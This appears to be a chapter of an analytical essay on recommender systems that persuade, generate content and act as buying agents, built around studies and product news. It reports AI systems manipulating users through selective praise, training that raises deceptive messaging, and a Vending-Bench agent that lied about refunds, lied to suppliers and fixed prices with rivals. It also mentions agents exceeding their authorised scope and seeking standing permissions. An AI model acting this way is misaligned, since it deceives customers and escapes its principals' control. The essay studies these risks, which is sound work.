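| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
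|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral text | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

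The most useful comparison for the restricted-action-space argument is between the two chatbots in the second and third rows, which had the same catalogue, search tool and display but different instructions about what to write. Changing the instructions raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no statistically significant difference. A conversational recommender does not necessarily influence people much more than a list does, but its text makes that possible.

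The persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books, but they also added caveats to the others or described them briefly and flatly. Conversations with more of this selective neglect were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book. The experiment didn't vary these tactics separately, so it can't show that they caused the difference. If they did, a rule against false or exaggerated praise would miss much of the problem.

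Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots created genuine conviction, because when participants could exchange their book for one dollar, those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. This conclusion seems too generous. Only 30% to 39% of participants kept their book in any version, so the test was not a sensitive measure of whether people had chosen well. About 5% of participants in the persuasive versions also changed their minds about keeping the book once they learned what had happened.

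*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how readily models follow a seller's instructions against a user's interest. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), most of the 23 models tested in that study recommended a more expensive sponsored flight. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the test on twelve models and reports that users could defeat the sponsored recommendations by asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens. A table makes it harder for a model to leave out the cheaper flight or describe it dismissively.

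In all of these experiments, someone told the model which product to favour, so they test what a company could deliberately do with a chatbot, not whether a recommender rewarded for sales would discover the same tactics by itself. The tactics are clearly within such a recommender's action space, though, and Salvi and colleagues found that they work on people.

There is less evidence from products in use. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 responses to real shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google Search. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a personal preference in 79% of responses, as if it had tried them. Gemini did so in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so the confident wording doesn't reflect a stable judgement.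 The large difference between companies also suggests that such wording is a design choice rather than an unavoidable part of recommending in text. The audit did not measure whether the wording influenced anyone, or show that ChatGPT learned this wording because it increased sales or ratings.

### Advertising beside the answer

Companies now have a direct financial reason to care about what chatbots recommend. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that in October the company was expanding them to 89 countries in total, and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

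OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT selects an ad by comparing the available ones with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Ads carry a label and appear separately from the answer. OpenAI doesn't show them to users it believes are under 18 or to subscribers on the more expensive plans, and it doesn't show them near topics such as health or politics.

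ChatGPT in effect contains two recommenders. One ranks advertisements and has a commercial objective, since in most campaigns advertisers either pay for clicks or have the system aim for a result such as a purchase. The other is the language model that writes the answers. OpenAI says it optimises this model for helpfulness and that advertising does not influence the answers.

The results from Salvi and colleagues suggest that this separation matters a great deal. An advertisement next to a neutral answer resembles their placement versions, where promotion had little effect, whereas an answer that argued for the advertiser's product would resemble their persuasive versions. But the separation is a policy about training and instructions, and it doesn't restrict the language model's action space. Advertising could also influence the answers indirectly. If a company chose between two versions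 of a chatbot partly by advertising revenue, it would favour the version whose answers led people to shop more, even if neither had instructions to sell anything. OpenAI's stated policy would exclude this, but outsiders can't easily check compliance without access to the company's objectives and logs.

Competitors have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Google can place ads above, below and, in some markets, within its AI Overviews, while Anthropic says it will keep Claude ad-free. Researchers are also working on ways to put ads inside the reply. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) discusses how to make these ads fit the conversation and says platforms would have to mark where they appear.

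OpenAI's plans may also make it harder to tell an advertisement from a conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI planned to let users ask questions about an advertisement before buying, and in September the company began testing business-sponsored agents with a few American advertisers. Ines can learn from a label that such an agent works for a mixer company, but in the e-book experiment, more than half of the people who had a warning and clear labels still chose what the chatbot was promoting.

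## Recommenders that create or edit the content

A content-generating recommender can change or create what it recommends, unlike the chatbots in the e-book experiment, which could describe a book however they liked but couldn't change it. Some of these recommenders only write the notification that announces a video, others make a cover image or an advertisement, and a few produce a whole article or video. Premise 2 of the restricted-action-space argument is false for all of them, because their actions aren't limited to lists of existing items.

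### Notifications

Suppose the video service picks the bread lesson to get Ines to open the app on Saturday morning. It leaves the lesson as its creator made it but writes the notification that appears on her phone.

At Kuaishou, people can write only a few thousand of these notifications a day, far too few for the number of videos. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the work. One model turns a video's frames, speech and title into a detailed description. A language model trained on about 70,000 past notifications then uses the description to write several candidates in different styles, such as suspenseful, emotional or practical. A third model predicts which candidate will get the most clicks.

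To train the third model, Kuaishou sent different notifications for the same video to small groups of users and compared the click rates. Because the video was the same, a popular creator or an appealing topic couldn't explain a difference in click rates. The model picks the better of two notifications about 74% of the time.

In a live test, the new notifications had a 14.08% higher click-through rate than the ones they replaced. Another language model had written the old ones, so this is not a comparison with human writers. The number of people using the app each day rose by only 0.067%, which suggests that most of the extra clicks came from people who would have opened the app anyway.

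Bie and colleagues also tried training the writing model directly on predicted clicks. They warn that celebrity names and specific numbers attract clicks, so this training can teach a model to add them even when they are unrelated to the video. They held the method back because they considered the risk of invented facts unacceptable.

In the deployed system, the click predictor mainly selects among finished candidates. If one candidate falsely promised Ines a loaf in ten minutes, the predictor might select it, but that selection alone would not make the writing model more likely to generate another false promise. Clicks still influence the writing somewhat, because the writing model's training gave more weight to past notifications with high click-through rates.

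### Covers and advertisements

A service could also show each viewer a different cover for the same video. *ICG* (Bian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generates a new cover from an item's title, its existing image and a profile of the viewer. For example, a 27-year-old teacher who likes cartoons would get a cover in a cartoon style.

No dataset contains the ideal cover for each person, so Bian and colleagues train the image generator with rewards. Two public models score the image's general appeal and its fit with the text. A third model, trained on which items people clicked on or rated highly, estimates how much the viewer would like the cover. The training also keeps the image close to its caption. In tests on public data about short videos and films, human raters preferred the generator's covers to those of three other methods. But a cover can appeal to someone and still mislead them about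 the video, and the third model does not measure that separately.

Advertising systems can change the video too. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ByteDance tested on TikTok. It starts with a product description and the advertiser's footage, then picks from more than a dozen strategies, such as replacing the music, recombining clips or generating scenes modelled on successful ads. A language model writes a detailed plan, and other software turns the plan into a video. The system tailors each ad to a product, not to an individual viewer.

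To learn which ads work, the system made 12 versions for each product and showed them at random to a reserved share of users. Once each version had at least 1,000 views, the versions with the highest and lowest click-through rates became a training pair. A reward model trained on about a million such pairs correctly predicted which version had the higher rate 60.85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Further training on this kind of feedback raised click-through by 2.72% and purchases or other conversions per click by 2.63%.

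Clicks can also reward clickbait, so Bu and colleagues trained a second reward model on human judgements of quality. It agreed with people about which of two ads was better 69.5% of the time, but it picked the ad with more clicks only 53.3% of the time. They then compared different rewards by asking both models to judge the resulting ads against ads from the untrained version:

| Reward | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on quality |
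|---|---|---|
| Predicted clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

The same models supplied the rewards and scored the results, so these figures probably overstate the improvements. Still, training for clicks improved quality very little until the engineers also rewarded quality.

### Articles on demand

In June 2026, Meta said it would remove a feed of AI-generated articles from its Meta AI app. According to Infobae's *Meta prueba un 'feed' de artículos 'clickbait' generados por IA* (2026), the feed showed some users cards with an eye-catching headline, an image and a few lines of text. In one headline, a royal butler had settled the debate about whether to pour the milk first. A journalist at The Verge traced the story to a 2018 BBC comedy. Another article described an experiment with a fake Rolex that the journalist thought was made up.

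PCWPlus.hu's *A Meta saját AI-kattintásvadász hírekkel kísérletezett* adds that the app wrote the full article only after the user tapped on the headline, so the headline could attract a tap before there was an article to support it.

Meta told The Verge that the feed was a limited test it had no plans to continue. The announcement followed questions from the press, so it is weak evidence of whether people liked the articles.

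OpenAI has also closed Sora, its app for AI-generated videos. Sora's users wrote the prompts and its recommender only chose among the finished videos, so the recommender was still a ranker even though the videos were AI-generated.

### From predicted codes to a new video

Cheng and colleagues built a system at Kuaishou that makes new video ads to match the tastes it predicts. It runs in the advertising section of a platform with more than 400 million daily users.

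Each existing video has a semantic ID, as in other generative retrieval systems, but here the ID has two parts. The content codes describe what the video is about, such as a kitchen mixer, and the style codes describe its look, rhythm and mood. Two ads for the same mixer, one a calm demonstration and the other a fast comedy, could share content codes but have different style codes.

To separate the two parts, a captioning model writes one description of a video's content and another of its style. An encoder combines the video with each description to produce two embeddings, z₁ for content and z₂ for style. The training then adds a penalty for overlap:

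(z₁ · z₂)²

This is zero when the two embeddings are at right angles, so it discourages them from carrying the same information. The system then converts each embedding into its own series of codes.

When Ines opens the app, the recommender uses her profile and history to predict both sets of codes, which takes about a tenth of a second. Suppose the codes describe a kitchen mixer, shown in a calm style with close-up shots. An ordinary generative retrieval system would discard the codes if no video matched them, but Kuaishou's system can use them as instructions for making a new video.

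An instruction model translates the codes into a script that describes each shot, including the scene, camera movement and pacing. It learned this from scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for existing videos. For an advertisement, it also receives information about the product.

Three agents then produce the video. The first plans the pictures, the second adds speech and music, and the third adds subtitles, effects and a call to action, such as an invitation to buy. All three are the same language model with different instructions and tools, including video generators. They can revise the result up to twice. In a blind comparison with videos from a fixed production process, human judges preferred the agents' video 53% of the time and the other video 34% of the time.

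Making a video takes about three minutes, far too long for Ines to wait. The system therefore keeps finished videos in a cache, a store in which it can look them up by their codes:

- If a stored video matches both the content and style codes, Ines sees it at once.
- If a stored video matches only the content codes, she sees that one, and the system puts the missing style in a queue.
- If nothing matches the content codes, she sees the video with the nearest codes, and the system gives the missing one priority in the queue.

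### The reward

The training treats user feedback as the objective, with minimum standards for interest match and quality. In slightly simplified notation, the reward for a candidate y is

R(y) = F(y) − λₘ · max(0, τₘ − M(y)) − λ_q · max(0, τ_q − Q(y))

F(y) is user feedback, which combines real clicks, likes and purchases with engagement that Kuaishou's ranking models predict. M(y) measures how well the script and video match the predicted codes, and Q(y) measures the quality of the pictures, sound and effects. τₘ and τ_q are the minimum standards for M(y) and Q(y). The penalties for missing them, λₘ and λ_q, change during training according to how far the results fall short. The quality standard applies only to the agents that make the video.

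Suppose a mixer ad has a feedback score of 0.5, the minimum match is 0.7 and λₘ is 2. If the ad's match is 0.6 and its quality is acceptable, its reward is 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. A match of 0.7 would raise the reward to 0.5, but a match of 0.9 would raise it no further. Once an ad meets both standards, only user feedback can raise its reward.

Neither standard requires the ad to be true. If the video falsely claimed that the mixer was silent and this persuaded more people to buy it, the formula would favour the false claim. Preventing this would require a separate safeguard, such as a review before the ad goes live. The "interest match" also compares the video only with the system's prediction of what Ines wants, which may be wrong.

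Like OneRec's objective, the formula has no term for what Ines does on later visits, so it gives the system no incentive for user tampering.

### The gain from generated videos

In live tests, the full system earned 1.87% more advertising revenue than Kuaishou's existing generative retrieval system. Cheng and colleagues attribute this gain to the personalised videos, but their results suggest that about half of it came from the separate content and style codes. These codes raised revenue by 0.90% even when the system still chose from existing videos.

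Compared with Kuaishou's older recommender, the version with the new codes earned 4.460% more and the full system earned 5.462% more. The full system therefore earned about 0.96% more than the version with only the new codes (1.05462 / 1.04460 ≈ 1.0096). This difference can't be credited entirely to generated videos, because the full system also included the new reward training. The published results have no confidence intervals, so it is hard to know how precise these figures are.

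### How individual the videos are

The codes could in principle describe a different video for everyone. Cheng and colleagues tested four content codes and four style codes, each with 8,192 possible values, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations.

In practice, the system can't make that many videos. If each takes three minutes to make, one production line running all day could finish 480. Making one new video a day for each of 400 million users would take more than 800,000 production lines. The cache avoids this by showing the same video to many people, so the ad Ines sees tonight may be one the system made last week for somebody with similar tastes. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many people see each video or how often a stored video matches all of the predicted codes.

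Sharing videos in this way may not lose much. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which 1,300 Americans in total read short posts asking for donations to charity. People wrote some of the posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the others. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of reader.

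Readers could like or dislike each post. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5's posts scored 0.64 on a scale from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like), compared with 0.54 for human posts. In both experiments, GPT-4.5's tailored posts scored no higher than its generic ones, and those tailored to the wrong reader scored lower. In the second experiment, readers gave a larger share of a ten-cent bonus to tailored posts than to generic ones (13.7% against 11.1%), counting human and GPT-4.5 posts together.

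The tailoring distinguished only 24 types of reader, and nobody had trained GPT-4.5 on the readers' responses. A system that knew more about people might gain more from personalisation. But the results suggest that a well-written message for a broad group can get most of the engagement, and that a recommender that misjudges a person's tastes can do worse than one that doesn't personalise.

### Training to win an audience

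*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model on an audience's preferences makes it less honest. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories, all based on real source material.

For each source, a language model wrote two versions of a message. Another language model simulated 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the versions and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model to produce messages like the ones the majority preferred. The results below come from a variant of the training in which the writing model also learned to predict the comments. GPT-4o checked for deception in messages written before and after training.

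| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 188.6%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less deceptive, so greater popularity does not always come with more deception.

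The paper's abstract can also mislead readers. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different ways of training Llama.

Some of the deception may be carelessness. One trained model's output described a watch case as silicone when the source didn't mention the material, a detail that could help to sell the watch. Another model's output put the number of people killed in a bombing at 80 when the source gave at least 78. That change seems unlikely to win over readers, but the check still counted it as disinformation.

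Most of the evidence about popularity comes from simulated people. In the one test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training therefore made the descriptions more appealing to real people too, but the test doesn't show that the false claims were the reason.

As with the chatbots that learned to please simulated users, none of this required a long horizon, because each message succeeded or failed on its own.

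### Content designed from the reward

Some methods decide what would score well before they write anything. Lei, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Influence to Language*, adapt social media posts so that they will spread within a chosen group. A model trained on reposts from X estimates how likely members of the group are to pass a post to one another. The method then searches for the embedding with the highest estimate:

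e* = argmax [L(e) + λ · R(e)]

Here e is the embedding of a possible post, L(e) is its predicted spread, and R(e) is higher when e resembles the embeddings of real posts. Without R(e), the search might settle on an embedding that doesn't correspond to any sensible post.

A language model then describes the theme, structure, rhetoric and emotion that a post with this embedding would have. Other models rewrite the user's text and create an image to fit the description. The method repeats this from several starting points and keeps the version with the highest predicted spread. Lei and colleagues mainly measure success by the same kind of prediction, so their results don't show that real people would share the posts more.

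A ranker rewarded for clicks can promote a misleading video only if somebody has already made one, whereas a content generator can work backwards from the reward and produce whatever scores well. Some of what it produces will suit viewers better than anything in the catalogue, such as a bread lesson for somebody with a small oven like Ines's. It may also find mistakes in the reward. The reward model for TikTok ads scores the wrong ad higher in about two out of five pairs, so a generator that searches hard for high scores has many errors to exploit.

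Human creators also chase clicks, and clickbait is much older than language models, but a human creator has to agree to make each item. The baker who filmed the bread lesson may have a reputation to protect, or may refuse to promise a loaf in ten minutes. If the service starts to reward false promises, creators will take time to notice, and some will never go along with it. The same change in the reward can alter every new item a generator makes after the next round of training.

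People still have some control over these systems. Advertisers provide facts about their products, and TikTok's experts wrote the strategies and the quality standards. But they set rules for many items at once, and nobody has to take responsibility for any particular item.

### New items, same screen

A generator also weakens premise 5, the claim that a ranker's lists can't bring about dangerous changes that raise its later reward. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender could polarise users only because the catalogue already contained articles from the opposing side. A generator with a long horizon could write articles to polarise users. The systems described here have short horizons, but engineers could lengthen them.

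Kuaishou's system also differs from a ranker in that its choices today can affect what it can show tomorrow. If it predicts codes for Ines that match no stored video, it adds a new video to the cache. Making that video takes about three minutes of production time, so in a very limited sense the recommender can obtain computing power through its outputs. But it can use that power only to make another ad, and its reward has no term for a larger cache or more computing power.

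Like a video from the catalogue, a generated video affects the world only through the people who watch it. It could ask Ines to do something, as Kuaishou's ads already ask viewers to buy. A ranker could show her an appeal against a new law on recommenders only if somebody had made one, whereas a generator could make its own. But a finished video can't respond to her doubts, so the system would have to infer them from her clicks and try again with another video.

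## Agents that use tools, keep memory and buy for the user

If Ines sees a generated advertisement for a mixer, she still has to order it herself. Some agentic recommenders could place the order for her. An agentic recommender runs on a language model that plans over several steps, calls other software and may keep a memory of its users. If it can call the right software, it can affect the world without first changing what Ines watches, reads or believes.

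### The four parts

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo list four capabilities. Planning means breaking a goal into smaller tasks. Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a product search or a stock check. Memory carries information from one step, or one session, to the next. The decision loop connects these parts. The system uses its results so far to pick the next action, and it stops when it estimates that it has reached the goal or has nothing useful left to try.

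The language model itself only writes text. To search for flights, it writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool, the city and the dates. Other software runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The system's action space therefore depends on which requests that software will carry out. In *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), the action space includes dialogue (asking, explaining, negotiating), tool calls (retrieving, ranking, browsing the web) and, in some systems, actions such as adding an item to a cart, making a reservation or scheduling something.

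Memory needs one rule for writing and another for reading. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo write the first as

Ωₜ₊₁ = Ωₜ ◇ C̃ₜ

Here Ωₜ is the memory at step t, C̃ₜ is a short summary of what happened in that step, and ◇ is whatever rule merges the two. The reading rule then selects the entries relevant to the current task. In the paper's example, a customer ordering a party cake mentions that two guests can't eat gluten. The system stores that fact and retrieves it one turn later, when it searches for chocolate cakes. If the summary is too short, it could omit the gluten restriction. A system that never deletes anything from memory could also keep applying a preference that the customer has since given up.

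A ranker's logs also affect its later choices, but they record what Ines did, while an agent's memory may contain the model's own conclusions about her. If the agent stored "doesn't mind paying more" after one expensive purchase, that note could lead it to recommend expensive things for months.

### Booking a weekend away

Suppose Ines asks an assistant for a weekend in Lisbon with a baking class, for at most $700. The assistant asks for her dates and finds a flight for $340, a room for $260 and a class for $130. That comes to $730, so it searches again and finds a room for $210, which brings the total down to $680. It then makes the arrangements. Some of its steps change nothing outside the conversation, and others change a good deal:

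| Step | What changes | Can Ines undo it? | What the agent can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights and rooms | Very little | Nothing to undo | Nothing new |
| Store "no flights before 9 a.m." | Her profile | Yes, if she can see and delete the entry | Use the preference in later sessions |
| Message the guesthouse about a late arrival | The owner learns her plans | No | Negotiate, if the owner replies |
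| Get access to her calendar | The agent can read her appointments | She can withdraw access, but the agent may have copied details | Plan around her appointments, and perhaps change them |
| Reserve the room | Other guests can't book it | Usually, until a deadline | Nothing new |
| Pay for the flight | Her money is gone | Depends on the fare | Nothing new |
| Get permission to spend up to $100 without asking | Later purchases can skip her approval | She can end the permission, but some purchases may be final | Buy things on its own |

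How hard a step is to reverse has little to do with whether it gives the agent more options. Buying a non-refundable flight may be the most expensive mistake in the table, but it doesn't give the agent any new actions. Calendar access gives it new actions until Ines withdraws it, which she can do with a tap.

The test drawn from Turner and Ofer's exchange distinguishes a ranker from an agent that can ask for permissions, because only the agent can add to the actions available to it later.

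Whether the agent has a reason to ask for standing permission to spend depends on its objective. Suppose it earns one point per completed purchase and proposes ten purchases a month, all under $100, of which Ines approves six. Standing permission to make purchases under $100 would then earn it four extra points a month, and would count as a valuable resource in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. If the agent instead earned points for Ines's satisfaction with each purchase, the four she would have refused could easily lower its score.

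Even when the reward covers only a single task, access that the agent obtains in its third step may help it complete a booking in its tenth. A short horizon therefore gives less protection here than it did with OneRec, at least when a task has many steps and some involve new permissions.

### What the research systems do

Most recommender agents in the research literature can do far less than the Lisbon assistant. Lin and colleagues found roughly 30 papers on agentic recommendation from 2024 and about 90 from 2025. They grade systems by autonomy. L0 is a passive ranker, L3 is a system that selects its own tools, L4 is a single agent that plans, and L5 is several agents working together. L6, a society of agents, is only a concept. More than 40% of the papers are at L4, but Lin and colleagues stress that many current systems still output a ranked list instead of completing a task.

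In *AGENTICREC*, for example, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-using recommender agent on Amazon purchase data. Its four main tools retrieve a summary of the user's tastes, product details, statistics about past behaviour, and similar users or products. The agent receives 20 candidate products, one of which the user went on to buy, and returns its top ten.

The reward depends on where the agent ranks the purchased product. It is 1 for first place, about 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third, and keeps falling further down the list. Leaving the product out earns −0.5. An invalid answer, or more than ten tool calls, earns −1. The agent also gets a 0.1 bonus if it used a tool and ranked the right product first. Li and colleagues restrict the bonus to correct answers because an agent could otherwise call tools just to collect it.

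The training applies this reward to the whole sequence of tool calls, so looking up a price can become a means to a better ranking. This is literally an instrumental goal, but it is harmless because the tools only retrieve information and the only output is a list drawn from 20 products. AgenticRec is therefore still a ranker by the definition used for the restricted-action-space argument. It also ranked well, with the best result on 19 of 20 measures in its main comparison.

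Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo distinguish between agentic structure and agentic control, which the word "agentic" tends to conflate. A party-planning system with specialised parts, tools and a memory could always search for cakes, then decorations, then party favours, and finally check that everything matches. It would be agentic in structure but not in control, because the engineers fixed the order in advance and the system couldn't decide to ask another question or stop early.

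In tests on representative samples of Amazon shoppers, a single call to a language model was Pareto-efficient, meaning no alternative did better in one respect without doing worse in another. Splitting the work among several agents helped mainly with shoppers whose histories varied widely.

An agent's reach, meaning what its actions can affect, is hard to judge from its structure or control. A fixed script that ends by charging Ines's card can harm her more than an autonomous planner with ten read-only tools. Agents that adjust a live recommender have a different kind of reach because their actions affect every user at once.

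### Whose agent is it?

Two shopping agents with the same tools may serve different people. Retailers including Walmart are putting agents on their own sites to keep customers and increase sales, according to PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026). Uber Eats has a tool that fills a basket from a photo of a shopping list or a recipe. Osmonbekov's *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (2026) reports Uber's claim that these baskets are roughly twice the average size. This isn't good evidence that the tool persuades people to buy more, because someone who uploads a grocery list was probably planning a large order anyway.

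An agent that served only Ines could compare one shop with its rivals, or tell her not to buy anything. Some researchers want to place such an agent between the user and a platform's recommender. Lin and colleagues describe two designs. In iAgent, the agent looks up outside information and helps reorder an already ranked list. RAH keeps a library of the user's personality, goals and values, and uses it to filter and prioritise candidates.

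If the user's agent can only reorder the platform's list, it is a ranker with a very small catalogue. It can push clickbait to the bottom, but it can't show Ines a video that the platform left out. To do that, it would need to search elsewhere, and it might need her accounts to act on what it found. Protecting a user from a platform that has few ways to influence her may therefore require an agent that has many more. Anyone who wanted to manipulate her would also find the library of her values extremely useful.

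"The user's agent" also describes a product's purpose, which can differ from how its maker earns money. OpenAI doesn't yet take a share of the purchases its agents make, but News' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026) says the feature could become a source of revenue. OpenAI would then earn more when its users bought more, which could affect the agent in the same indirect ways as advertising.

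An agent can buy for a user only where the seller allows it. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, citing privacy and security, while steering shoppers towards its own agent, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. Amazon's concerns could be sincere and also serve its commercial interests.

Recommenders may also work differently for agents than for people. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, studied Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents can post. They tested nine methods of predicting which forum an agent would join next. Suggesting popular forums, or forums that tend to share members, worked better than learning a profile of each agent. If agents have few lasting tastes, a recommender can't gain much by changing those tastes. But Moltbook's agents weren't doing tasks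 for anyone. A shopping agent with a memory of Ines's preferences might behave more like a person, and a recommender might be able to influence what went into that memory.

### Buying with approval

OpenAI first tried selling inside ChatGPT with Instant Checkout, which began in September 2025 with a limited set of merchants, but later moved away from it. On 13 November 2026, the company introduced a payment system for agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first to require a security check for every purchase without giving agents the user's card details. The system is initially available to American Pro subscribers through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots.

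The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* sets out the steps:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. The agent finds a product and prepares the order.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card.
4. The user approves the payment with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, which creates a record of what the agent may buy.
5. The payment network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and charges the real card.

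The agent also passes the user's address and contact details to the shop. An approved payment doesn't guarantee an order, so Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* advises customers to check for the shop's confirmation.

In the Lisbon table, this is spending that gives the agent nothing new afterwards. The token works for only one transaction, so approving a flight doesn't let the agent buy a hotel room. Other companies have chosen similar rules. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that Shopify added a checkout in October that lets outside agents prepare a purchase for the buyer to approve.

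Approving a purchase gives the user much more control over the payment than over the choice. Ines would see the room the agent picked, but not the cheaper one it passed over. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people also made the final choice, but the chatbots could still sway it.

Agents may not always need approval for each purchase. In October, Walmart announced separate profiles for agents, according to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. Customers approve each purchase by default, but they can let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart may still ask for approval below the limit, and agents can't see card details or change the payment method. OpenAI also plans to let users approve purchases in advance by amount, category or period.

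Visa, which helped to build OpenAI's wallet, expected in June that most purchases would involve human approval at first, according to Fortune (2026). In The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, Visa executive Jack Forestell imagined an agent asking after a thousand approvals, "Do you want me to just not check?" The question could help a user who was tired of approving routine purchases such as milk, but an agent that earns a point per purchase would also have a reason to ask it.

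Few people so far let an agent decide what to buy. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a survey by the identity company Okta in which 67% of consumers were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without review, and 31% were likely to. Actual use is even lower on some services. Osmonbekov reports that outside agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries, or about one in 635,000. DoorDash counted several hundred agent orders in total. Muse and dots had launched only in September, and a typical customer needs 50 seconds to order an Uber, so these figures may be a better guide to rides and takeaways than to purchases that take more effort. With so little real use, almost all the evidence about how buying agents behave comes from tests.

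### Mock shops and a vending machine

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had leading models shop on a mock website and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. A product's position on the page strongly affected what the models bought, though different models favoured different positions. The models tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to favour ones that the platform endorsed. Another AI could noticeably increase a product's sales by making small changes to its description to appeal to these buyers.

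Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, also from 2025, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents accepted the first offer much too readily. Gagan Bansal and colleagues estimated that responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. An agent with this bias might book Ines into whichever guesthouse answered first.

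These agents made poor purchases in predictable ways, even though nobody had given them a harmful goal. That predictability is useful to sellers. A platform that knew which position on the page an agent tended to choose could influence its purchases with an ordinary ranked list.

Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, gives an agent a narrow goal and a fairly wide choice of actions. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. When Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced the test in 2025, the main problem was that models lost track of the business. In one run, the model decided to close the business, treated the continuing daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

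Later models became better at making money, but some of their methods were less ethical. Andon Labs told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a simulated year, and published the results in February 2026. The model finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. It told a customer that a refund was on its way and then decided not to pay it. It also falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, to get a lower price. In a version with competing machines, it arranged with its rivals to keep prices up.

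The instruction gave the model a strong reason to behave this way, and Andon Labs saw signs that the model had recognised the simulation, so it might treat a real customer better. But the instruction mentioned only the bank balance, and the model lied without being told to.

None of these systems is a recommender. The vending agent never advises anyone what to buy, and the mock shoppers have no users whose later behaviour could produce a reward. But the Lisbon assistant has email and money, which were the vending agent's main tools. "Maximise the bank balance" is also about as narrow a goal as "maximise minutes watched", so the vending test supports Omohundro's point that a narrow goal doesn't limit the means an agent will use.

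The vending agent's incentives apply less well to recommenders. A false promise of a refund helps an agent only if its objective ignores what the customer does next, so a recommender rewarded for repeat bookings might do worse by making one. Money was also the vending agent's final goal, so its success at making money is little evidence of whether an agent with another goal would gather money as a means. Vending-Bench also doesn't test whether an agent would resist correction or try to obtain access it hadn't been given. There is evidence on unauthorised access from outside the shops, as AI companies disclosed several cases in 2026 in which general-purpose agents had gone beyond their authorised scope.

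## Agents that reconfigure the recommender itself

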